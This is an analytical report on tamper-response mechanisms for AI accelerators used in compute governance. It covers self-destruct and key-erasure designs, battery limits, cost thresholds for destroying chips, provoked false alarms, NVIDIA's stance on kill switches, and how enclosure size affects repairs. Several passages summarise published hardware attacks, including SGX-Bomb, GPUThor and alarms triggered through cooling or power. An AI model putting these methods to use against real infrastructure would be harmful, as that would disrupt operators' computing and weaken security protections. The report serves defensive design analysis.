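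Capacitors could be ready sooner, since a company other than the chip's manufacturer could add them, but their effect is harder to predict. A surge might destroy only the circuits nearest the point where it enters the chip, so engineers would have to test it on each model of accelerator. If the fuses holding the identity key survive the surge, a laboratory could try to read the key from the disabled chip. The tamper response therefore needs to erase secrets as well as disable the chip.

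The best evidence for reactive materials comes from work on memory chips. *Developing a highly responsive miniaturized security device* (Sevely et al., 2022) describes an add-on that can destroy a memory chip within a few milliseconds of detecting an intrusion. It fits on ordinary chips without a special design. The result may not carry over to an accelerator, which is much larger and sits against a powerful cooler.

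*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas, describes an attempt to destroy the secrets in an accelerator more reliably than zeroization can, using small explosive charges and components already on the market. A licensed team carried out eight tests on NVIDIA P100s, an older data center GPU. Four tests destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect.

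The speaker concluded that the method was suitable for immediate deployment, which goes well beyond these results. The tests show that an explosion can destroy a GPU, but that the outcome depends on the arrangement. The speaker left a certified container and better integration with tamper sensors to future work. An operator would also need permits, trained staff and rules for shipping and disposal. Until a container can reliably hold the blast, a false alarm could injure a technician as well as destroy a chip.

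None of the three flexHEG methods is ready for use on AI accelerators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classifies built-in off-switches, including flexHEG's tamper-triggered fuses, as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. The individual parts are more developed, since IBM sells cards that disable themselves by erasing a key and researchers have destroyed chips in the laboratory.

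### What happens when the battery dies

An attacker who can unplug an accelerator will try to work on it while it is off. The device then needs stored energy to read its sensors and respond. Capacitors that charge during normal operation slowly lose their charge, so they can't protect a chip that spends months in a warehouse unless a battery keeps them charged. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that shippers could instead supply power throughout the journey, much as they keep some goods refrigerated.

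A sealed device has very little energy for detecting tampering while it is off. IBM's 4769 uses a type of coin battery that holds about 3 watt-hours. The mesh-reading circuit Immler and colleagues built draws 0.6 watts in full operation, so one of these batteries would run it for about five hours. To last four years, the circuit would have to use less than a tenth of a milliwatt on average, about 7,000 times less than in full operation. A sealed device would therefore have to use much simpler sensors while it is off, or take sensitive readings only occasionally.

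Many security modules store their keys in memory that needs constant power, so the circuit can erase them by disconnecting the battery. A dead battery therefore has the same effect as a detected attack. IBM's 4769 gives a warning when its batteries fall below 2.75 volts and counts them as dead below 2.0 volts. If the warning is ignored while the card is in storage, the card becomes unusable. For an older model, the procedure in IBM's service instructions for disabling a card before replacing it is to remove both batteries.

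Other manufacturers have made the loss easier to recover from. A dead battery always wipes a Luna module, even if the customer has turned off deletion for other tamper events, but the customer can set it up again and restore its contents from a backup. Entrust's nShield Solo XC responds earlier, when the battery voltage is low. It erases its unprotected secrets, enters an error state and flashes an SOS in Morse code. It does the same if a sensor fails. This prevents an attacker from getting in by breaking a sensor, but a sensor that fails from age can also make the module erase its keys.

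Batteries would create a lot of maintenance work in a large data center. An operator with 100,000 accelerators that replaced each one's batteries every five years would make 20,000 replacements a year. If one in a thousand accidentally interrupted the power, 20 accelerators would lose their keys each year. Sealing in a battery that outlasts the accelerator would avoid this. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation's launch, so the battery would have to last at least that long. But an older chip can still be valuable for other work, and its owner would lose it when the battery ran out.

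A chip that needs battery power to destroy itself can be designed to do so when the battery runs low, but then an owner who forgets to change the battery loses the accelerator. Without this feature, an attacker can wait until the battery dies and then open the chip without triggering the self-destruction.

Petrie's security blocks avoid this problem when enforcing limits on use. Their allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so the chip stays locked without a battery. An attacker can still work on the unpowered chip but has to alter thousands of blocks without damaging the circuits they control. The blocks don't protect stored secrets this way, because a key in permanent memory remains when the power is off.

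### When it makes sense to destroy the chip

Whether to destroy a chip after an alarm depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and what destruction would achieve. Let p be the probability of an attack given an alarm, L the loss that destruction prevents if the attack is real, and V the value of the hardware. Destruction is worthwhile only if:

p × L > (1 − p) × V

The left side is the expected benefit, and the right side is the expected cost of destroying a healthy chip. The rule assumes that a chip is worth nothing to its owner after a real attack. Dividing both sides by p gives:

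L > V × (1 − p) / p

The fraction (1 − p) / p is the number of false alarms for each real one. Take an illustrative price of $35,000 for an accelerator and the earlier base rate of one real attack per 100 false alarms. Destruction then has to prevent a loss of more than 100 × $35,000, or $3.5 million. Other alarm rates change the result in proportion:

| False alarms | Real attacks | Loss prevented must exceed |
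|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | $350 million |
| 100 | 1 | $3.5 million |
| 1 | 1 | $35,000 |
| 1 | 5 | $7,000 |

If losing the chip also interrupts a large job, the cost of the interruption belongs in V too.

The secrets of a single customer's session will rarely be worth that much. Suppose a leak would cost the customer $100,000. Destroying the accelerator would make sense only if more than about a quarter of alarms were real. Erasing the session keys and clearing the memory would protect the same data, and the customer could reconnect afterwards.

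Model weights are worth far more, and a thief can keep using them for as long as the model remains useful. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a secure weight module, a dedicated device that would store a model's weights and do all the computation on them inside a tamper-resistant boundary. If the theft of a model would cost its developer $500 million, and destroying one accelerator were the only way to prevent it, a chip that destroys itself when it detects tampering would be worthwhile even with 14,000 false alarms for each real attack.

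But L should include only the loss that a milder response would not prevent. If zeroization stops 99% of real attacks on the same weights, destruction prevents an expected further loss of 1% of $500 million, or $5 million, which is only just above the $3.5 million threshold. If zeroization stops 99.5%, the figure falls to $2.5 million, and destruction is no longer worthwhile. Improving the erasure circuit may therefore be a better investment than adding a way to destroy the chip. Thiergart and colleagues give zeroization as their example of a response in their draft standard.

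Disablement is easier to justify when the chip's owner is the attacker. Erasing keys may not stop the owner from using the chip, so disablement can prevent losses that zeroization can't. Each alarm is also more likely to be real. In the earlier example of a company that tampers with 1,000 chips, 500 alarms were real and 100 were false. At that ratio, disabling a $35,000 chip at every alarm is worthwhile if it prevents a loss of more than $7,000 per real alarm.

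Nobody knows in advance whether an owner will cheat. If an owner is honest, every alarm is false, and the owner pays for each destroyed chip while most of the benefit of enforcement goes to other people. A regulator who wanted owners to accept automatic disablement might therefore have to compensate them for false alarms, which would require a reliable way to identify those alarms afterwards.

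## Shutdowns that an attacker triggers on purpose

A provoked alarm is a detection that an attacker causes on purpose to make the chip pause, erase its keys or destroy itself. The attacker isn't trying to get through the barrier, at least not yet. The sensor may be working as designed.

An operator who finds a dead accelerator might confuse a provoked alarm with several other events:

| Event | Who causes it | Why the chip stops |
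|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Nobody | An ordinary event moves a sensor's reading out of range |
| Provoked alarm | An attacker | He moves the reading out of range on purpose |
| Sabotage | An attacker | He breaks the chip or something it needs, and the tamper response plays no part |
| Misuse of a remote off-switch | Someone who has stolen or abused the authority to send commands | The chip receives a valid command to stop |

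If a regulator compensated owners for false alarms, an owner could deliberately trigger alarms in their own aging chips and claim the money.

### How a tamper alarm could backfire

The argument that tamper response can weaken security has four premises:

1. Some sensors react to conditions outside the sealed boundary, such as the temperature of the room.
2. An attacker can cause some of these conditions more cheaply than he can break through the barrier.
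3. The response makes the chip unavailable, either for a while or permanently.
4. After repeated losses, the operator loosens or removes the protection, and the attacker can then open the chip without setting off an alarm.

An attacker who only wants to deprive the owner of computing power can do so by setting off the tamper alarm. A thief who wants the keys needs the operator to disable the alarm first, because an alarm that erases the keys also stops him from stealing them.

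The best-known version of this argument for AI chips is Yonatan Cale's forum post *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches*. Cale is replying to proposals for an H100 that needs signed permission to run and destroys itself if someone removes the part that checks the signature. He thinks building the self-destruct mechanism is easier than deciding when to use it. If an air conditioning failure would make the chips destroy themselves, an attacker might sabotage the air conditioning. Cale can imagine an executive dropping the protection altogether after the operator has replaced the whole data center five times.

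Cale also considers the obvious remedy of letting the chips destroy themselves only in extreme conditions, but this would leave attackers more room to experiment. He concludes that ever stricter protection is probably a mistake, even for security, unless designers have a good answer to this problem.

The post is a thought experiment. Cale calls heat a "toy example" of an overcautious trigger, and mentions shaking and a long power failure as other examples. He doesn't estimate how likely such an attack is or what it would cost.

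### Thieves who set off the alarm first

Burglars have long set off false alarms to get past security. In January 2012, thieves repeatedly triggered the alarm at the Greek National Gallery without going in. The guards found nothing wrong and turned off at least one alarm, and the thieves then entered through a balcony door, according to an account quoted in *Using False Alarms to Disable Security* (Schneier, 2012). *Burglars Foil Alarm Systems* (Schneier, 2006) describes burglars who cut a closed store's phone lines, waited for the police to come and go, and then broke in.

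Anderson, in *Security Engineering*, describes deliberate false alarms as a denial-of-service attack on the people who respond. Many police forces stop sending a car to a site after three to five false alarms in a year, until the alarm company or a keyholder has checked the site. Experience with radar operators suggests that they perform worse once the false-alarm rate exceeds about 15%, and most people who respond to burglar alarms face a much higher rate.

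Attackers have also targeted infrastructure that many alarms share. Anderson describes thieves in New Jersey who cut three main telephone cables, knocking out phones and alarms in three police stations and thousands of homes and businesses. The thieves stole watches worth $2.1 million wholesale.

These cases are good evidence that people stop trusting an alarm that keeps going off. They are weaker evidence about AI chips, because a valuable object is still there to steal after a burglar alarm goes off, while a chip that erases its keys removes what the thief wanted. The thief then has to wait for the owner to load new keys, and he gains only if the owner also weakens the protection.

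Published attacks on hardware security modules have not relied on setting off a tamper alarm. Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* describes seven attacks on cryptographic processors, and none of them works this way. No attack of this kind on a payment terminal appears to be public either.

### Chips that software can lock

The closest precedent on a chip involves Intel's SGX, which encrypts part of a computer's memory and checks that nobody has altered it. If the check fails, the processor locks itself until someone turns the power off and on again. Intel's designers assumed that only an attacker with physical access could alter the memory.

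Rowhammer attacks, in which a program's memory accesses disturb neighboring memory cells, undermine that assumption. In *SGX-Bomb* (2017), Jang, Lee and colleagues used one to lock an ordinary desktop processor with a program that needed neither administrator rights nor physical access. The fastest successful attack took 283 seconds. When the researchers changed the memory's settings to imitate more vulnerable chips, the time fell to 30 seconds and eventually to one second.

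A cloud provider would have trouble stopping such a program, because SGX also hides the program's activity from the operator. *Another Flip in the Wall of Rowhammer Defenses* (2017) warns that an attacker could lock many cloud machines in a coordinated attack and potentially take down an entire provider. The lock does no lasting damage, but someone has to restart each locked machine.

Some NVIDIA graphics cards have a similar weakness. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) attacked the RTX A6000, a workstation GPU whose memory can correct one wrong bit in a small block of data and detect two. If the memory detects two wrong bits, the card stops all work until someone resets it. The attack caused such an error about once an hour on average, and recovery on a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes. An attacker who repeated the attack after each recovery could therefore disable the card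 for about a quarter of the time.

The consequences can also outlast a reset. After nine of these errors in one bank (a section of the memory), the A6000 raises a flag that marks the card as defective and eligible for return to the manufacturer. Lin and colleagues could trigger this flag within 18 hours. An attacker could therefore use software alone to get an operator to return a card.

This mechanism deals with memory faults, not tampering, and the attack did not cause errors on the GPUs with HBM that the researchers tested. NVIDIA's data center GPUs from the A100 onwards can also confine an error to the program that triggered it instead of resetting the whole GPU, which makes a provoked error much less useful to someone who wants to disrupt other people's work.

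There is no published case of an attacker deliberately triggering a tamper shutdown on an AI accelerator. This is little reassurance, because NVIDIA's public documents describe no tamper sensor that an attacker could trigger. Researchers could test the attack properly only on an accelerator that had such sensors.

### Which sensors an outsider can reach

Attackers can interfere with many kinds of sensors from outside. *SoK* (2025), a survey of such attacks, includes some that overwhelm a sensor so that it can't measure anything and others that make it return a believable but wrong value. In one example, electromagnetic interference through a power cable creates fake touches on a touchscreen. Overwhelming a tamper sensor could be enough to trigger an alarm if the designer chose to treat a failed sensor as an attack.

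But the sensors suggested for AI accelerators differ greatly in how exposed they are:

| Sensor or signal | Outside condition that could set it off | Could one cause affect many chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Loss of cooling | Yes, across a rack or building |
| Voltage | A disturbed power supply | Yes, if the disturbance gets past the power supplies and regulators |
| Regular "all OK" message | A network failure | Yes |
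| Radio response | Heat, or a change in fan speed | Possibly, if cooling fails |
| Light | Little, in an opaque enclosure | No |
| Active mesh | Little, apart from extreme temperature or strong interference | Unlikely |

Whether loss of cooling would do lasting harm depends on whether the designer makes overheating trigger a shutdown or an erasure. Accelerators already slow down or turn off when they overheat, and Entrust's nShield 5s merely shuts down at 95 °C. The Level 4 version of HP's Atalla module instead erases its secrets outside a set temperature range, so someone who controlled the temperature around it might be able to wipe it without opening it. A designer who mainly fears attackers chilling the memory could make only cold trigger erasure, so that a broken air conditioner wouldn't cause it.

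An attacker who never enters the building might be able to trigger shutdowns through the power supply, because customers of a shared data center can change its load. *Rented Oscillations* (Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who rents many GPUs under false identities and makes their power draw rise and fall together to attack the electrical grid. In tests on one GPU, the researchers could control these swings well up to about two per second but could not control them at all above about five.

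In a model of a whole facility, demand swung by 58% of its average when all the AI work rose and fell together, and by 12% when many independent jobs shared the load. Three large jobs with similar rhythms produced a swing of 29%, even though nobody had coordinated them.

The physical test had a much smaller effect. With permission, the researchers varied the load on some of the ordinary processors in one of the world's 20 largest supercomputers. The voltage at their laboratory, about a kilometer away on the same substation, moved by 0.2 volts from peak to peak. That is less than 0.2% of an ordinary mains voltage, and a tamper alarm in a training rack may have to tolerate swings of about 3% anyway. The effect could be larger inside the building or if more of the machine were used, but power supplies and regulators smooth out slow swings before they reach a chip.

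*Bit2Watt* (2026) also examines GPU workloads as a threat to shared power systems. It reports that the power draw of a single V100, an older NVIDIA GPU, can change at nearly 1 kilowatt per second, and extrapolates this to more than 1,000 megawatts per second for data centers as a whole. That rate would require about a million V100s to change their load at once.

Nobody has yet shown that a tenant could set off another tenant's tamper sensor through the power supply, so cooling is the more convincing example of a condition that is easier to cause than physically breaking into a chip. An attacker who gets into a building's control system could disrupt cooling without a focused ion beam or a specialist who can open a chip package.

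### What the alarm adds to sabotage

Someone with physical access to an accelerator can already pull it out of the rack or smash it, so a tamper response adds little to the harm they can do, and it may stop them from stealing secrets. NVIDIA's threat model excludes denial of service. The added danger comes from attackers who can trigger the response from a distance, on many chips at once, or without anyone realizing it was an attack.

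The SGX and A6000 cases show that an attacker can trigger a tamper response remotely when software can produce the signal that sets it off. An attacker would probably reach an accelerator in a sealed enclosure through the power, cooling and management systems it shares with other accelerators. A single cooling loop may serve thousands of accelerators, and an intruder on the management network may be able to reach as many.

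On shared systems, sabotage can also pass for an ordinary fault. A deliberately disabled pump may look much like a worn-out one. In the rented-GPU scenario, each job looks like an ordinary, badly optimized training run, and Alexakis and colleagues warn that someone looking only at the computing side could hardly distinguish a deliberate oscillation from an accidental one. They propose tracing the oscillations to particular jobs using the facility's power measurements. To detect another kind of attack, Lin and colleagues suggest watching for sudden rises in corrected memory errors, although the counter on the A6000 becomes unreliable after a few thousand of them.

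An attacker who controls the cooling can already stop the accelerators, because they have to turn off before they overheat. The tamper response helps him only if it makes the outage worse, which it doesn't if the chips resume work once the cooling is back. If the chips erase their keys, recovery takes hours or days longer. If they destroy themselves, the operator loses the whole fleet because of a pump fault that could have been repaired.

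### An hour's pause or $350 million

Suppose an attacker provokes an alarm on 10,000 accelerators that cost an illustrative $35,000 each. Four years contain about 35,000 hours, so an accelerator that lasts four years costs about $1 for each hour of its life. The two extremes are:

| | Every chip pauses for an hour | Every chip is permanently disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the hardware or running time lost | About $10,000 | $350 million |
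| What recovery takes | New permission to run, then a restart from saved work | 10,000 new accelerators |
| Successful attacks needed to cause $350 million in losses | About 35,000 | 1 |

The $10,000 doesn't include staff, electricity or lost business. Even if these made the pause 100 times as expensive, it would cost $1 million, or less than 0.3% of the hardware's value.

An attacker who spends $1 million breaking into a cooling system would gain little from pausing the chips once and far more from disabling them permanently. He might still choose a pause if the timing mattered, for instance if a hospital or an army depended on the accelerators that day. He could also pause the chips every hour, which would in effect shut the data center, although the operator could use them again as soon as the cause was fixed.

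Provoked alarms also change the earlier calculation of when destroying a chip makes sense. They belong with the false alarms, because destroying the chip prevents no theft. With 100 false alarms for each real break-in, destruction had to prevent a loss of more than $3.5 million. Now add one incident in which an attacker provokes 10,000 alarms:

(100 + 10,000) × $35,000 = $353.5 million

A single incident therefore raises the threshold about a hundredfold. A low false-alarm rate in testing can't rule this out, because ordinary reliability tests don't include attacks on the sensors.

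*Provably safe systems* (2023), which proposes hardware that acts only on mathematically proven permission, concedes that built-in destructive parts risk "becoming a denial-of-service vector". But it also points out that they make physical attacks less rewarding, because the attacker can't take over a destroyed chip. Which effect matters more depends on what the attacker wants. Self-destruction thwarts a thief who hopes to use the chip, but it helps a rival who wants the owner to have fewer working chips.

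Erasing keys falls between pausing a device and destroying it in severity. How much it harms the owner depends on whether they can reload the keys, as with Entrust's modules, or lose the device permanently, as with IBM's 4769.

### Would the operator give up?

There is good evidence from burglary that operators abandon a troublesome alarm, but none from data centers. Manufacturers already give up some tamper protection to keep devices available. Thales, for example, leaves the Luna 7's harshest tamper setting off by default.

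Cale's five replacements are the least realistic part of his story. Replacing 10,000 accelerators five times at $35,000 each would cost $1.75 billion. A company would almost certainly look for the cause after the first loss, and it would have cooling records, network logs and weeks to study them. The guards at a gallery had only a dark building and an alarm that kept ringing. The company could also repair the cooling system or change the temperature alarm without removing the mesh or the light sensors.

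A provoked alarm that only pauses a chip causes small losses, but it may make staff complacent more easily than a more damaging alarm would. They may get used to restoring the chip without looking inside. An attacker could then open an accelerator on a day when he expects staff to restore it without checking.

Regular tests can help keep staff alert. Anderson cites figures from US airports, where inspectors try to sneak test weapons past baggage screeners. About 20% get through when inspectors test a checkpoint several times per shift, compared with 60% to 75% when they test it only once. A data center could open a few enclosures on purpose and check whether anyone investigates.

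When a regulator requires the protection, the operator can't simply turn it off, but he can complain that it destroys healthy chips. A run of expensive accidents would make a strong case for relaxing the rules, so an operator who wants to escape them could deliberately trigger alarms in his own data center and blame the weather. The regulator would need evidence from outside the operator's control, because the operator keeps the cooling and power records.

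Cale is more hopeful about data centers that the defender controls. He imagines accelerators in something like a military base and assumes that a thief would need months to make stolen ones useful. The tamper response then doesn't have to work perfectly, technicians can open the enclosures for repairs, and the main task is to notice a break-in. Several parties could also monitor a shared data center. This removes much of the need for a highly sensitive alarm, but security then depends on all the parties acting when they notice a breach.

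### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

In August 2025, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued that its GPUs do not and should not contain kill switches. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, Chinese regulators had summoned the company a week earlier over suspected tracking features in its H20 chip. US legislators were also proposing that exported AI chips verify their location. NVIDIA had a commercial reason to object, since its revenue forecast would have been about $8 billion higher without the halt to H20 sales.

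NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls built-in controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It argues that a hardware switch is a single point of failure, and that good security uses several layers so that no single flaw can compromise a system or shut it down. NVIDIA cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 US government encryption device that gave the authorities built-in access, and says researchers found basic flaws in it. NVIDIA accepts features such as a phone's remote wipe because they are optional software that the user controls.

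Advocates of hardware mechanisms had addressed much of this three months earlier. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss the Clipper chip, and warn that an agency with the power to restrict AI chips would become a target for attackers who want to disrupt legitimate work. They suggest several safeguards:

- Each chip could enforce agreed rules locally, so that it has less need to send data to a regulator.
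- Chips could share information only with the owner's knowledge and consent.
- Several countries could have to approve any change to the rules, and chips would reject a change that lacked their approval.
- Designers could publish how the mechanism works, so that owners can check it for hidden functions.
- Chips could vary in design, so that an attack on one design would affect only a fraction of them.

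These proposals address the objection about secrecy and reduce the power of any single authority, but a flaw in the switch would still be a risk. No one has tested any of them on a large fleet of AI chips.

NVIDIA's statement concerns remote control and doesn't discuss tamper sensors. Its objections carry over only in part:

| Objection | Remote off-switch | Local tamper sensor |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen key could disable every chip at once | Applies | Doesn't apply if the sensor accepts no outside commands |
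| Someone else could disable the chip without the owner's consent | Applies | Applies to provoked alarms, and to a sensor that the owner didn't agree to |
| A flaw in the hardware would be permanent and common to many chips | Applies | Applies |
| One failure could stop the whole system | Applies to the authority that sends the commands | Applies to shared cooling or power if the alarm reacts to them |
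| Hidden access could expose users' data | Applies to a secret backdoor | Doesn't apply to a sensor that only triggers a local response |

Keeping the tamper circuits out of reach of remote commands, as in the flexHEG design, doesn't prevent someone from heating the room.

Avoiding single points of failure can also make it easier to trigger the tamper response on purpose. Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading many sensors around an accelerator and letting each one trigger the response by itself, so that an attacker can't prevent it by disabling one part. But an attacker who wants to trigger the response then has to disturb only the most accessible sensor. Requiring several sensors to agree would make this harder, but an intruder could then get in more easily by disabling a few of them.

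## How much hardware to seal in one enclosure

The size of an enclosure determines how many accelerators a single false or provoked alarm can stop. It also affects how often someone has to open the enclosure to fix a fault, and each opening is a chance to tamper.

### From one chip to a whole building

An early flexHEG design put each accelerator in its own enclosure, together with its memory and a secure processor, as Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe. Petrie and Aarne later left the size open and considered anything from a chip to a data center. The main options compare as follows:

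| Boundary | Attack surface | Retrofit | Cooling | Exposed links | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | Smallest; one chip per break-in | Needs the chip's designer | All the heat crosses a thin wall | NVLink and PCIe | A fault inside usually means a new chip |
| Board | Small; one to eight chips | Needs a cover made for that board | Through the wall or by pipe | PCIe, and NVLink to other boards | Connectors and power parts can stay outside |
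| Tray | Medium; four accelerators in an NVL72 | Easier, if it fits a standard tray | Air or pipes | NVLink between trays; network | Drives and network cards are inside too |
| Rack | Large; 72 accelerators in an NVL72 | Easier still | Large pipes | Network only | Frequent openings |
| Building | Largest; thousands of accelerators | Little change to the machines | Unchanged | Outside lines only | Technicians work inside the boundary |

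An enclosure around the chip alone would probably force an attacker to use tools such as a focused ion beam, and the manufacturer can add it early in the supply chain. But Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding new hardware to all the leading accelerators would take one to four years. A tray or rack enclosure depends less on the details of the accelerator, so an outside company could develop it sooner. A larger enclosure has more room for flaws, though, and one break-in exposes everything inside it. Designers can also use both, since a sealed rack makes it harder to bring laboratory tools to a sealed chip.

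The enclosure's boundary also determines which connections need encryption. According to Petrie and Aarne, an H100 can exchange about 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink but only 128 over PCIe. Sealing one chip means encrypting both connections, while sealing the whole NVLink group means encrypting only the slower traffic that leaves the enclosure. NVIDIA's eight-GPU confidential mode for Hopper doesn't encrypt NVLink, so an enclosure for those servers would have to contain all eight GPUs.

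*The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) reports that these groups have grown from 8 GPUs to 72, with plans for 1,152. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think that a useful unit to enclose for agreements between states is the pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of accelerators that work together on one model. They suggest leaving a few feet of space around each pod to make it harder for nearby equipment to pick up stray signals.

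### Getting the heat out

A wall between the chip and its cold plate, the metal block that passes heat to the coolant, must be thin enough to let a B200's 1,200 watts through. But it keeps the pipes and pumps outside, where technicians can repair them without touching the seal.

If the cooler is inside the enclosure, the wall can be thicker, but something has to carry the heat through it. Air cooling needs openings in the wall, which Petrie and Aarne suggest filling with a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inside. They also suggest using radio waves to check that nobody has changed the foam's shape, but a running fan caused constant false alarms in one of the radio experiments described earlier. Air-cooled trays are also taller than liquid-cooled ones, so fewer fit in a rack and the cables between accelerators have to be longer.

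Liquid needs smaller openings than air, but they are still large compared with the holes that a good mesh can detect. The flow of water required is:

flow = P / (c × ΔT)

Here P is the heat, c is the heat capacity of water (about 4,190 joules per kilogram per degree) and ΔT is the water's temperature rise. For 72 chips at 1,200 watts and a rise of 10 °C, the flow is about 2 kilograms, or 2 liters, per second. At a speed of 2 meters per second, that requires a pipe about 3.6 centimeters across, or 120 times the width of the 0.3-millimeter holes in the drilling tests. A single chip needs a pipe only about 4 millimeters across. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting a liquid-permeable protective layer across the pipe, much like the foam for air.

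A closed loop avoids the hole by circulating the same coolant inside the enclosure and transferring its heat to a separate outside loop through a heat exchanger in the wall. The exchanger reduces the cooling margin because the inner coolant has to be warmer than the outer. The inner loop also needs a pump, and if the pump is inside the enclosure, nobody can replace it without opening the wall.

### How often accelerators need repair

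The failure rate that matters for an enclosure is how often a technician has to touch the hardware. This is much lower than the rate at which faults interrupt jobs, which is what large operators tend to publish. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years of errors on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The average GPU server had an error every 67 hours but took only 0.3 hours to return to service. Staff typically restarted the server and replaced a GPU only if that didn't work. If every error had required opening an enclosure, staff would have had to do so about 130 times a year for each server. An enclosure therefore has to let operators reset and restart the hardware from outside.

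*DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of second-hand GPUs, provides the closest figure to a hands-on repair rate. In one year, a cluster of 128 V100s needed eight replacements of GPUs, CPUs or network cards, or 6.25 per 100 GPUs. Resets and other software fixes cleared the other 86% of incidents. With only eight replacements, the true rate could plausibly be about 3 to 12 per 100 GPUs, and new GPUs may fail at a different rate from these old ones.

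Data from larger fleets suggest the figure is at least reasonable. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of them. If each server holds eight GPUs, that is about 8 hardware interruptions a year for every 100 GPUs. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the paper estimates a failure every 18 minutes, which is nearly three times the Meta job's rate of interruptions from all causes per GPU.

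Many of these interruptions wouldn't require a repair. For instance, rebooting usually fixed the operating system faults, and the team traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven machines. *ReviveMoE* (2026), which proposes a faster way to recover from failures, cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% per month at IBM, where many failures needed repair by the vendor. If those rates are per server, with eight accelerators in each, they amount to 3 to 7.5% per accelerator per year.

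Newer chips could be more or less reliable. On Delta, uncorrectable memory errors affected only 6 of 848 GPUs from the A100's generation, and staff probably replaced those six. But *Leto* (2026), which describes a system for restarting failed training jobs, cites a production study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s, possibly because H100s have more memory.

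### The odds of having to open it

Let f be the probability that an accelerator needs a hands-on repair within a year, and n the number of accelerators in the enclosure. If the faults are independent, the chance that none of them needs a repair is (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability that someone has to open the enclosure is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With the measured rate of 6.25% and the low and high ends of its plausible range, the formula gives:

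| Accelerators inside | f = 3% | f = 6.25% | f = 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| 4 (NVL72 tray) | 11% | 23% | 40% |
| 8 (typical server) | 22% | 40% | 64% |
| 72 (NVL72 rack) | 89% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The uncertainty about f matters a lot for a server but very little for a rack, because a rack will almost certainly need a repair within the year. If f is 6.25%, a rack of 72 would need 4.5 repairs a year, or one about every 81 days. A group of 1,152 would need one every five days.

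The formula assumes that accelerators fail independently, so it overestimates the number of openings if a coolant leak damages several at once and a technician could fix them all in one visit. But a tray or rack also contains drives, cables and power supplies that can fail, and repairing them would require more openings. In the Meta job, drives, network switches and cables caused almost 10% of the interruptions. Designers can keep some of these parts outside the enclosure, as the makers of bank security modules did with batteries.

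### Scrap or a repair procedure

If nobody may ever open an enclosure, a faulty cable can force an operator to scrap working accelerators. At a repair rate of 6.25%, an operator who has to discard each eight-accelerator enclosure after its first fault loses 40% of them in the first year. With one accelerator per enclosure, the operator loses about 6%, including chips that had failed anyway. An enclosure that can keep running with a dead accelerator avoids most of the extra loss.

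Allowing repairs saves the hardware but requires a procedure that the owner can't use as cover for tampering. Harack and colleagues suggest that an inspector from the other side watch every repair. In practice, the enclosure might first erase its secrets. The technician would then replace the part, and the inspector would look for anything added or altered. The two would reseal the enclosure before anyone loaded new keys.

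Any such procedure can go wrong in several ways:

- An inspector can miss a small modification, or take a bribe.
- A technician can weaken a sensor on one visit and exploit it on the next.
- If opening the enclosure normally destroys the accelerators, someone has to turn off the self-destruct mechanism first. Anyone who steals the authority to do this can get in safely, and a mistake can destroy working chips.
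- Waiting for an inspector keeps the hardware out of use. Harack and colleagues say the cost of having inspectors present for all work on the chips still needs study.

An enclosure that only erases its keys doesn't need an off-switch for authorized repairs, because the custodians can load new keys afterwards. This design makes repairs safer but protects less well against an owner who wants to use the chips without permission.

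Larger enclosures also expose more healthy accelerators during each repair. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators with an annual repair rate of 6.25% needs 6,250 repairs a year, or about 17 a day, whatever the size of the enclosures. If each accelerator has its own enclosure, technicians open each enclosure about once every 16 years. With eight accelerators per enclosure, each accelerator is exposed about once every two years, and with a sealed rack of 72, about 4.5 times a year. A corrupt technician would therefore have far more opportunities to reach any given accelerator in a sealed rack.

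Better diagnosis could prevent some unnecessary openings. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz et al., 2026) describes an AI system that Google uses to diagnose faulty machines. The system cut downtime by 18.3% on GPU platforms and 16.1% on TPUs, Google's own accelerators. These figures are for downtime, not the number of repairs, so the effect on openings could be larger or smaller.

### Spare accelerators inside

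Experienced cloud providers hold 2 to 6% of their servers in reserve, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. With small enclosures, an operator can similarly keep spare enclosures and swap them in. A large enclosure needs its own spares inside, because an accelerator in another rack can't easily join a tightly linked group. Petrie and Aarne compare these internal spares to the extra memory in solid-state drives, which replaces regions that wear out.

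Suppose a sealed rack holds 72 accelerators but its work needs only 64. At a repair rate of 6.25%, the eight spares have about a 96% chance of lasting one year but only a 49% chance of lasting two. At 3%, their chance of lasting four years is slightly better than even. The operator could then open the rack every year or two instead of every 81 days, but would have to buy 12.5% more accelerators.

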